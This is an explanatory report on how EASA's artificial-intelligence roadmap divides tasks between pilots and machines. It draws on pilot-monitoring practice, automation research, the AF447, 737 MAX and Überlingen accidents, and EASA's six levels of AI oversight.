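# Human and machine roles in future aviation under EASA's AI roadmap

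## How flying tasks are divided today, and who sets the rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the European Union's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft. Since publishing a roadmap for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2020, its staff have been working out which tasks of pilots and air traffic controllers a machine may take on, what the people must still be able to do, and what evidence a manufacturer must provide first. Very little of this is law yet. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which developers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules. Airliners have used extensive conventional automation for decades, so the debate about AI starts from a settled division of work between two pilots and between the pilots and their machines.

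### Two pilots, two roles

An airliner's captain and first officer divide the work into two roles that don't depend on rank. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, reads the checklists and watches both the aircraft and the other pilot. According to the reference entry *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the commander decides before each flight who takes which role, for the whole flight or for a part of it such as the approach and landing, so a captain may spend the flight monitoring a first officer. Pilots can also swap roles in the air. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, advised that a pilot flying who has to attend to something distracting should exchange duties with the other pilot, as the trade outlet 50skyshades reported in *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring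 Roles*. It gave this advice because operators' manuals did not always define the two roles clearly.

The most important duty of the pilot monitoring is the cross-check, which means comparing what the pilot flying and the aircraft are doing with what both pilots expect. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), published by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), gives an example in which a crew expects a strong, shifting wind at the destination. Before the approach, the two pilots agree on the highest groundspeed they will accept, the display where the pilot monitoring will read it, and the height below which exceeding that speed means a call to go around (to break off the landing and climb away). The pilot monitoring then knows what number to look for and what to call out.

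In another of IFALPA's cases, an aircraft approaching in icing conditions with a tailwind slows down less than usual, and both pilots notice. The pilot flying assumes that the approach will work out as it normally does at the home airport. The pilot monitoring is uneasy but gets stuck trying to understand the cause and speaks up too late to save the approach, so the crew goes around. Rank can also make speaking up harder. Air Pilots' *Effective Monitoring* (2025), a safety note from a British professional body, traces many monitoring problems to the "authority gradient" between two colleagues of unequal standing.

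European law requires two pilots for commercial air transport on every turbojet aeroplane and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Commercial air transport means carrying passengers, cargo or mail for payment, as defined on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A six-seat jet carrying paying passengers therefore needs two pilots, while a nine-seat turboprop may fly with one if its operator meets extra conditions. Manufacturers have asked EASA whether one of an airliner's two pilots could sleep during part of the cruise while the other flies alone, and Rutten and colleagues were studying that proposal.

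### The force of EASA's documents

The two-pilot rule binds airlines because it is part of a regulation, which the European Commission adopts from EASA's drafts. EASA also issues acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, such as *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ORO* (2014). An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way of meeting a rule, but *Annex III Organisation Requirements for Air Operations* (2018) allows an operator to use another way with prior approval. Guidance material explains the rule. A Notice of Proposed Amendment is a draft for public comment and is not binding. EASA's *NPA 2014-25* (2014), for example, proposed how relief pilots should take over in flight, including the handover, the seating and the minimum altitude for transferring duties.

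A roadmap has even less force, since it is a plan of the agency's own work. A concept paper lists the objectives EASA expects applicants to meet in future. The most important one here is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024. The levels classify AI systems by how much they may decide and who can intervene. EASA wrote that the paper is not definitive guidance, but that applicants can use it to prepare for approval until rules or acceptable means exist. It also reserved the option of bringing the paper's objectives into individual certification projects, so manufacturers of machine-learning products have good reason to read the paper even though it is not binding.

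### Programmed automation and machine learning

The two most important machines in today's cockpit are the autopilot and the flight management system. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold the altitude, heading or path the pilots select. The flight management system stores the route, calculates speeds and the point at which to start descending, and sends steering commands to the autopilot. On a normal airline flight, the pilots fly by hand for a few minutes after take-off and a few before landing. In between, they select settings, type in data, check both and monitor the flight. If one pilot mistypes a waypoint, the system will steer towards it as precisely as towards the right one, so the other pilot checks the entry.

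Engineers wrote every instruction these systems carry out. Kirwan (2025) writes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that in ordinary programming, the machine does exactly what its programmers specified, provided its inputs are stable, and a software analyst can explain why. For altitude hold, for example, someone wrote a formula that turns the gap between actual and selected altitude into a pitch command, and a tester can compare the formula with its requirement line by line.

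Nobody can write a formula for what a runway looks like through a camera in drizzle at dusk. Developers instead collect many images, label the runway in each, and adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels closely enough. The result may work very well, but no single line corresponds to "recognise a wet runway", and its behaviour on scenes unlike the training images has to be established with evidence. The challenges EASA lists include whether the data are complete and representative, whether the model might behave in unintended ways, and how far people can understand a complex model. EASA wants to adapt existing methods for finding development errors, which do not cover these matters.

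Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow how a complex AI model reached its advice unless its designers add a layer of explanation. That claim holds best for large neural networks, since some small machine-learning models are simple enough to follow without one.

How a system is built does not determine how much it may do. A programmed autoland system lands an airliner, while a machine-learning model that predicts climb rates for air traffic controllers, one of the use cases in EASA's concept paper, does not operate any controls.

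### Deciding who does what

Engineers call the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines function allocation. Research on it began with air traffic control. In 1951 a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future control system, with a list of what each side did better. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven entries, which come to this:

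| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
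| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Critics have objected for decades that this ignores fatigue, motivation, cost and how tasks depend on one another, and that it assigns each task entirely to human or machine even where either could do it. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the question of "who does what", arguing that a machine that makes up for one human weakness creates new weaknesses elsewhere. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains most of what designers have automated, and they point out that Fitts's group never meant it to be beyond question. The group had written that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Neural networks now routinely do pattern perception, which the 1951 list assigned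 to humans.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a more detailed scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each class to a different degree. They also assumed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

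A runway change shortly before landing illustrates the four classes. Suppose an airliner is 9,000 feet above the airport with 35 nautical miles left to fly when the controller announces that the wind has turned and traffic will now land in the opposite direction. The new route is only 22 nautical miles long.

- **Acquiring information.** The pilot monitoring takes down the new runway, asks for the latest wind and surface condition, and finds the right chart.
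- **Analysing it.** On a normal three-degree descent an aircraft loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so 9,000 feet take roughly 28 miles, before counting the distance needed to slow down. With 22 miles left the aircraft is too high. The flight management system can work this out, and a performance program gives the landing distance on the new runway.
- **Deciding.** The crew can accept the runway and descend more steeply, ask the controller for a longer route, or refuse.
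- **Acting.** One pilot enters the new approach, the other checks it, and the autopilot follows it.

Today the computer does most of the arithmetic and steering, while the crew gathers much of the information and makes the decision. Designers could change any part of this division. A speech recogniser could pick the runway out of the controller's message. An assistant could suggest asking for a route ten miles longer, or could agree that route with the controller and load it without waiting for the crew. Each change would save the crew effort at a busy moment. But pilots learn what the aircraft is about to do partly by typing in a new approach, so a crew that only receives the finished plan has to learn this some other way.

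### What automation leaves to people

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable tries to remove the operator but leaves them every task the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

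Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who used to control a process smoothly may, after months of watching, overshoot and correct like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, so the plant relied on skills that their successors would have no chance to acquire.

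Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory work by Norman Mackworth which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Airline pilots in cruise have more to do than Mackworth's subjects, including radio calls and fuel checks, so the half hour is a warning rather than a measured limit for pilots. Bainbridge also argued that if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, even an attentive person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this kind of monitoring an impossible task.

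In 1951, Fitts's group described monitoring as one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert and proposed that machines should monitor people.

Bainbridge's five-page paper is mainly about process plants and draws on other people's experiments, some of which favour automation. In one, manual control was better when there was a single thing to control, but an autopilot was better in a busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they had time to think. She concluded that automation moves the difficulty, and that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most spending on training.

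A pilot who suddenly has to take over must regain situation awareness. IFALPA uses the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, in which a pilot perceives the relevant elements, comprehends what they mean together, and projects how they will develop. Each part can fail separately. In the icing approach, both pilots perceived that the aircraft was not slowing as it should. The pilot monitoring was still working out what this meant when the time to speak passed, and the pilot flying projected a normal ending. Automation can weaken all three parts by making the pilot a passive recipient of information, and the display may not show the relevant information at all.

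People also misjudge how far to trust the machine. Over-reliance means accepting its output, or ceasing to check it, when it is wrong. Under-reliance means ignoring or overriding it when it is right. Long periods without trouble encourage over-reliance. The harm from under-reliance is easier to miss. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's advice as well. In another study she quotes, people left most of the work to the computer when things were quiet and overrode it much more often when they were busy and had the least attention to spare. She wrote that, whatever the workload, people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

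## Three accidents that turned on the division of tasks between crew and automation

Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people to handle rare, difficult situations fits the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected unexpectedly and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave one crew opposite instructions. The automated systems in these accidents did not use machine learning.

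### Air France 447: a sudden handover

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. A few minutes after the captain left the cockpit, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The account of what followed comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority.

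| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying took the controls and soon raised the nose sharply |
| 11 seconds | The pilot monitoring called out that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand airspeed display was correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds; the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept the nose up |
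| About 1 minute | All three airspeed readings agreed again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned; the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses lift, and lowering the nose restores it. Before the failure, the A330's computers would have blocked any command that took the aircraft into a stall. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a reduced mode without that protection, just as the pilots received manual control at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. The faulty readings cleared after about a minute, but by then the pilot flying had climbed and lost so much speed that the aircraft was stalling.

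Several of the aircraft's systems had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the central display showed the crew only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and protections. The pilot monitoring lost valuable time reading these messages. He could not easily see his colleague's sidestick, but he noticed the climb on the instruments and asked him several times to descend. Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared, then reappeared with a command to climb.

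The stall warning made things worse. When the speed readings fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. The warning therefore stopped deep in the stall and started again when the pilot flying finally pushed the nose down and the speed readings recovered.

Authority between the pilots was unclear too. The captain had never formally named a deputy, but he had implicitly chosen the pilot flying, who had 807 hours on the type, over a colleague with 4,479. After the disconnection, the more experienced pilot took the lead, though neither said so. At one point he took over the controls, and the other pilot took them back without saying anything.

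BEA's review of earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost airspeed readings in cruise suggests that the accident was not simply the result of two weak pilots. Those crews hadn't applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They landed safely because they kept the aircraft roughly level. The long nose-up input on flight 447 remains unusual, and BEA offered several explanations for it but could not choose between them. Neither first officer had trained in manual flying at high altitude.

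After the accident, EASA prohibited one model of probe on the A330 and A340 and allowed at most one probe of the successor model per aircraft. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and approaches to a stall. It now requires the captain to name the relief pilot, who sits on the left and monitors. BEA also asked EASA to require regular high-altitude stall exercises.

The safety assessment had graded a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", a middle grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected crews to steady the aircraft and quickly find the right procedure. BEA wrote that the accident did not bear out the assumptions about crew behaviour behind that grade. EASA's test pilots then repeated the assessment in a simulator and confirmed the grade. But test pilots who are there to assess blocked probes aren't surprised by them, and surprise is central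 to BEA's explanation of the accident.

### The 737 MAX: a function that kept acting

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), meant to prevent stalls. When the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It needed no command or approval from the pilots.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. Boeing had not told MAX crews about MCAS. Mechanics had installed the faulty sensor before the previous flight, on which the aircraft behaved in much the same way. That flight's crew left an incomplete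 entry in the defect log, and nobody fixed the problem before the next departure.

The aircraft thus repeatedly pitched nose-down for no reason the pilots could identify. Although they had authority over everything on board in principle, MCAS could repeatedly move a powerful control surface because of one wrong reading, and the pilots had to work out what was moving it before they could stop it.

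Boeing had graded a malfunction of MCAS as "major", the same grade as the A330's loss of airspeed, and this grade also depended on a prediction of how pilots would respond. Boeing followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and MCAS kept reactivating. KNKT concluded that these assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect.

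In the second accident, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by wrong sensor data. US and French investigators published separate comments on the report, which Flightradar24 described as unusual. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held that the sensor failed because an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information on MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised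 the Ethiopian investigators for leaving out the pilots' performance.

This doesn't change the basic sequence, since the NTSB agreed that MCAS, fed with false values, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The disagreement over documentation still matters for design. If the NTSB is right, the second airline had a description of the function and its crew still lost the aircraft. Reading a bulletin prepares pilots less well than practising the failure with several alarms sounding at once, and not every pilot necessarily absorbs a bulletin that reaches the airline.

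Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, stays off when they disagree, and acts once per event instead of repeatedly. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the control column. New manuals describe MCAS, and pilots train for its failure in a simulator.

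### Überlingen: two instructions at once

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals, calculate whether the aircraft are about to collide, and select opposite manoeuvres. A voice then announces a resolution advisory, "climb" in one cockpit and "descend" in the other. On the aircraft involved here, the system only advised and the pilots did the flying.

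On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Lake Constance. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both, and one controller was working alone while a colleague rested. The management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had tolerated this practice for years, according to the official causes listed by the Aviation Safety Network.

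The controller saw the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reported from the cockpit recordings that, at almost the same moment, the system issued a "climb" command in the Tupolev and a "descend" command in the Boeing. The Boeing's pilots followed the command. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out the command to climb, but another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. Eight seconds before the impact, the system issued a command to climb more steeply. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, records that all 71 people on board died.

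Each party acted sensibly on what it knew. The controller had no display of the TCAS advisories and believed he had solved the problem by sending one aircraft down. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between a controller with a radar picture and an automatic voice. The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They would also have missed if both crews had followed TCAS, as the BFU stated. They collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.

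Whether the Tupolev's crew broke a rule depended on which rules were applied. Albright points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US regulations clearly gave the advisory priority over the controller, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets worldwide standards, did not address the conflict. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. Japan had already had a near miss in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines jets an instruction that conflicted with its advisory. The jets, with 677 people on board, missed each other by about 35 feet.

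The BFU argued that the only workable procedure was for the crew to follow the advisory at once and tell the controller afterwards, because there may be no time to discuss it. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give the advisory precedence. According to a Swiss finding that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, two aircraft still came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles of each other near Bern in June 2011, after one crew began to follow its advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions.

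### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Despite these accidents, the long-term record strongly suggests that automation makes flying safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) groups jets by cockpit technology and gives ten-year average accident rates. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too damaged to be worth repairing.

| Generation | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
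|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | More capable autopilot and automatic thrust | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management system, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Electronic flight controls with protection against stalls and other extremes | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The first two rows end around 1981 and 2008, when those fleets were shrinking, so comparing all the rows mixes improvements in the aircraft with general improvements over time. The last two rows are fairer to compare because both cover the ten years up to 2025. Airbus' *Accident Rates* records no fatal loss of control on a generation 4 jet in the last decade. Over its whole history, which includes flight 447, generation 4 has had 91 per cent fewer fatal losses of control per flight than generation 3. Airbus credits this reduction to the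 protections that flight 447 lost when its probes froze.

Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. Its definitions place the A330 in generation 4 and the 737 MAX, which lacks the newer flight controls, in generation 3, so the two MAX crashes count against the older group. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, so perhaps 150 to 200 million over the decade. Moving the two crashes to generation 4 would raise its rate from 0.04 to about 0.05 fatal accidents per million flights. The Air India 787 crash of June 2025, which Airbus left out because investigators had not yet settled its cause, would add a little more. Even then, the generation 4 rate would be lower than the generation 3 rate.

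It is harder to say how much of the gap automation explains. Airbus itself also credits training, regulation and safety culture. Airlines that can afford good maintenance and training probably also fly more of the newer jets, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

A newer aircraft isn't necessarily safer. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the 737 MAX a rate of 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, against 0.08 for the previous version of the 737. The MAX figure comes entirely from the two MCAS crashes, over roughly 7 million departures. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 1 per million, so these rates can't show that the MAX was worse. The evidence for that comes from the accident investigations, which identified the mechanism behind the crashes.

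The same goes for the three cases together. They were chosen because something went wrong between crew and automation, and nobody files an accident report when a pilot takes over smoothly or a protection prevents a stall. They therefore can't show how often such failures happen, or whether people or machines cause more of them. They are much more useful for disproving assumptions. Anyone who certifies a system on the assumption that crews will diagnose a failure within seconds has to account for the crews who did not, and the earlier airspeed incidents and the near-collisions in Japan and Switzerland suggest that these crews weren't unusual.

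### What carries over to machine learning

A pilot who suddenly has to take over faces much the same difficulty whether the system that stopped working was programmed or trained. If a landing aid based on machine learning failed at 300 feet, the crew would need to know at once that it had failed, what it had been doing and which protections they had lost. The designer's estimate of their reaction time would need testing on crews who didn't expect the failure. The 737 MAX also shows the value of limiting a function's authority, because a function with little authority can be wrong without killing anyone, whether it was programmed or trained.

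The Überlingen collision challenges the idea that human override is the safe default. EASA wants the end user of most AI-based systems to be able to intervene, and the Tupolev's crew did intervene, against the machine's advice. When two machines have coordinated their advice, an override by one crew can be the most dangerous choice. Designers of systems that coordinate with each other will need a priority rule, and pilots will need to practise it, because the 2011 incident happened years after ICAO had put such a rule in writing.

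Learned models fail differently from the machines in these three accidents, which all did what their engineers had specified. The autopilot disconnected on inconsistent data, MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a high angle-of-attack reading, and TCAS calculated a manoeuvre that would have worked. Investigators could therefore point to a specific design choice, such as the 60-knot threshold or the single sensor feed, and engineers could change it. When a learned model misidentifies a runway, the cause may be a gap in its training data. Retraining it to close that gap may alter its answers elsewhere, so the maker needs fresh evidence for the whole model.

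The A330's computers detected the fault by comparing three airspeed sources, but a learned model can produce a wrong answer that looks like any of its right ones. Unless its designers build in an independent check, nothing will disconnect and no alarm will sound. The pilots may then face the reverse of flight 447, in which an automatic system stays engaged when it should disconnect.

Some of the fixes needed no AI. On flight 447, the aircraft's systems had already identified the inconsistent airspeeds, and one programmed message would have told the crew. BEA asked EASA to study such a warning.

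## EASA's levels of AI, sorted by who decides and who can intervene

EASA classifies AI systems by whether the person or the machine decides, and by what the person can still do once the machine has acted. The scale it published in 2024 has six levels, from a display that gives a pilot extra information to an aircraft that flies with nobody monitoring it. A similar difference separates MCAS, which moved the stabiliser without anyone's approval, from TCAS, which announced a manoeuvre and left the flying to the pilots. The scale covers only systems that contain machine learning, so it excludes MCAS, TCAS and ordinary autopilots, however much they do without human help.

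### From Roadmap 1.0 to Roadmap 2.0

In October 2018 EASA set up an internal task force on AI, and in February 2020 it published the result as Roadmap 1.0 (EASA, 2020), which contained a first version of the scale. The EU's ethics guidelines had just named human oversight as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA translated oversight into three levels: a machine that assists a human, a machine that works with a human, and a machine that works without human intervention during the operation.

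The middle level was modeled on the airline cockpit. At the old Level 2A, the human performed a function while the machine monitored, and at the old Level 2B, the machine performed it while the human monitored. The old 2A came close to what Fitts's group had wanted in 1951, a machine that monitors people. The old 2B gave the human the monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) replaced that pair with cooperation (2A), in which the AI helps the human reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks, and collaboration (2B), in which both pursue a shared goal and can redivide the tasks. Whether the machine performs or monitors no longer determines the level. A system that only watches the pilot and raises an alarm would now probably count as Level 1, because it informs but does not act.

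In 2020 EASA reported industry forecasts of single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. By 2023 the forecasts had moved to 2035 for single-pilot airliners and 2050 or later for autonomous ones. EASA itself sets no target. It also wrote in 2023 that available technology could not yet adapt and handle uncertainty as well as an autonomous aircraft would have to.

EASA calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. By this definition, a cargo drone that flies a fixed route with nobody watching counts as advanced automation, even though it is at the top of the scale.

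Both roadmaps organise the evidence an applicant must provide into four building blocks. EASA gave two of them broader names in 2023, changing "learning assurance" to "AI assurance" and "explainability" to "human factors for AI".

Every applicant must first carry out the full trustworthiness analysis. It includes a description of the system and its users, the choice of an AI level, and assessments of safety, information security and ethics. AI assurance covers the system's development. Its core is learning assurance, the planned evidence that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on data it has not seen. AI assurance also includes explanations for engineers and data recording for accident investigators.

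Human factors for AI concerns the pilot or controller who uses the system. This block contains the guidance on teaming and on operational explainability, which means giving the end user understandable and timely information on how the AI reached its result. Roadmap 1.0 illustrated the need for explanations with an image classifier that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately by looking for snow in the background. A user who saw only its answers would trust it until it mistook a dog in the snow for a wolf.

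Safety risk mitigation deals with the uncertainty that remains. EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open a model's "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective. In 2020 it listed remedies including keeping a human in command, enclosing the model in programmed rules, having an independent AI monitor it, and checking its output so that a conventional backup can take over. The last resembles the A330's switch to a reduced mode on flight 447.

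### The six levels and four kinds of oversight

The full classification table is in Issue 02 of the concept paper. EASA built it on the four classes of function from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. HARVIS, a European research project, had already separated functions in which a machine supports a person from those the machine performs automatically. EASA then divided the automatic functions by the kind of oversight the end user has.

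| Level | Name | Function given to the AI-based system | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
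| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable |

Under directed oversight, the end user can actively monitor the tasks given to the AI, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under supervised oversight, the end user can still intervene in every action, but the AI makes some decisions and takes some actions relatively independently, while both maintain a shared picture of the situation. Under safeguarded oversight, the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it. Depending on the procedures and on what has happened, the end user may then take back partial or full authority. In non-supervised operation, no end user takes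 part, so nobody can override the AI.

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. This definition fits Level 2A badly. In its table, EASA gives the end user full authority at that level, yet one of its examples of a 2A system continues a landing without waiting for the pilot's approval. In the same paper, EASA also describes Level 2 as a partial release of authority to the machine. These statements are compatible only if a pilot who could have cancelled a decision counts as having approved it.

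### One landing at each level

Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud towards a runway with a decision height of 200 feet. At that height the pilots must see the runway or its lights, or else go around.

A Level 1A system might find the runway in a camera image and outline it on a display. The pilots see more but still make the decisions as before. EASA places all such support at Level 1A, from sorting incoming information to predicting what will happen next.

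A Level 1B system helps the pilots choose between courses of action. Advice on whether to go around, which both roadmaps mention, belongs at this level. The AI may offer many options or just two, and it may omit some. EASA's simplest example is a suggested radio frequency that the pilot either accepts or changes. The pilots keep full authority, but a crew in a hurry may never think of an option the system did not show.

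A system reaches Level 2A when it carries out a course of action itself. In EASA's example, the system either continues the landing or goes around at decision height, and a pilot can still go around after the system has chosen to land. EASA also classifies as 2A an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach once the pilot has decided. On an airliner, this would mean extending the flaps and landing gear.

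The pilot's power to intervene is less useful when time is short. At 140 knots on a normal three-degree path, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so it touches down roughly 16 seconds after passing 200 feet. In that time the pilot has to notice the system's decision, compare it with the view outside and act. This seems feasible when the system is deciding whether the runway is in sight, and pilots already do something similar when a programmed autoland system is flying. It would be much harder if the system had based its decision on thirty readings that the pilot could not review in time. Directed oversight is a capability of the end user, so a manufacturer that claims Level 2A ought to test whether ordinary crews can exercise it in the seconds available.

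At Level 2B, human and machine can change the division of work during the approach. EASA describes a descent in which the AI manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot handles attitude and trim. The pilot normally leaves the throttles alone but can still intervene. If a long radio call distracted the pilot, the two might agree that the AI should take over attitude as well. EASA's example of such a system is a virtual co-pilot that talks to the pilot in natural language. This only works if the pilot and the AI understand the situation the same way, which EASA does not expect of a Level 2A system.

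EASA illustrates Level 3A with an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and terminates one drone's flight after an alert. In the landing example, the aircraft would make its own decision at 200 feet without anyone monitoring each approach, and a remote operator would step in only if an alarm sounded. At Level 2B a person can intervene in every decision or action, but at 3A only when safety requires it. An operator watching other flights could hardly make sense of an alarm in 16 seconds, so the system would have to raise it much earlier or go around by default.

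Level 3 also affects who is accountable for the operation. EASA considers that the end user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, but it expects to need specific provisions once the machine has full authority.

At Level 3B, the aircraft lands with no one able to stop it. EASA has changed where this level starts. Roadmap 2.0 (2023) based the boundary on whether a human could override the machine, and mentioned a drone that has lost its control link as a possible 3B case. Issue 02 (2024) bases it on whether an end user is present at all, and leaves the boundary for later refinement. If a supervised aircraft loses its link on final approach and lands by itself, the landing is 3B under the 2023 wording, but its level is less clear under the 2024 wording because the aircraft still has an end user who can't reach it.

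### How an applicant chooses the level

The applicant proposes the level and has to justify it. The level applies to the high-level task on which person and system interact, such as landing the aircraft. EASA warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions, because that can produce too high a level. For example, a runway detector identifies which parts of an image belong to the runway many times a second, without pilot approval. This function would look like Level 3B on its own, but it is Level 1A as part of a display for pilots. Applicants also leave out of the classification any tasks that only the human performs and any performed by software without machine learning.

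If a system fits several levels, the highest one applies. A system that outlines the runway, recommends whether to land and can land by itself is Level 2A, even at an airline that uses it only as a display. On an automation scale, the level may rise and fall with the phase of flight or after a failure, but EASA's AI level stays the same because it is an input to the development process.

A static level makes sense for certification, because a manufacturer has to collect its evidence before the system enters service, and the evidence has to cover whatever a crew might use the system for. If the level changed with the mode in use, developers would have no fixed set of objectives to work towards. But a static level doesn't help a crew in flight, so designers have to show pilots separately which tasks the computer is handling.

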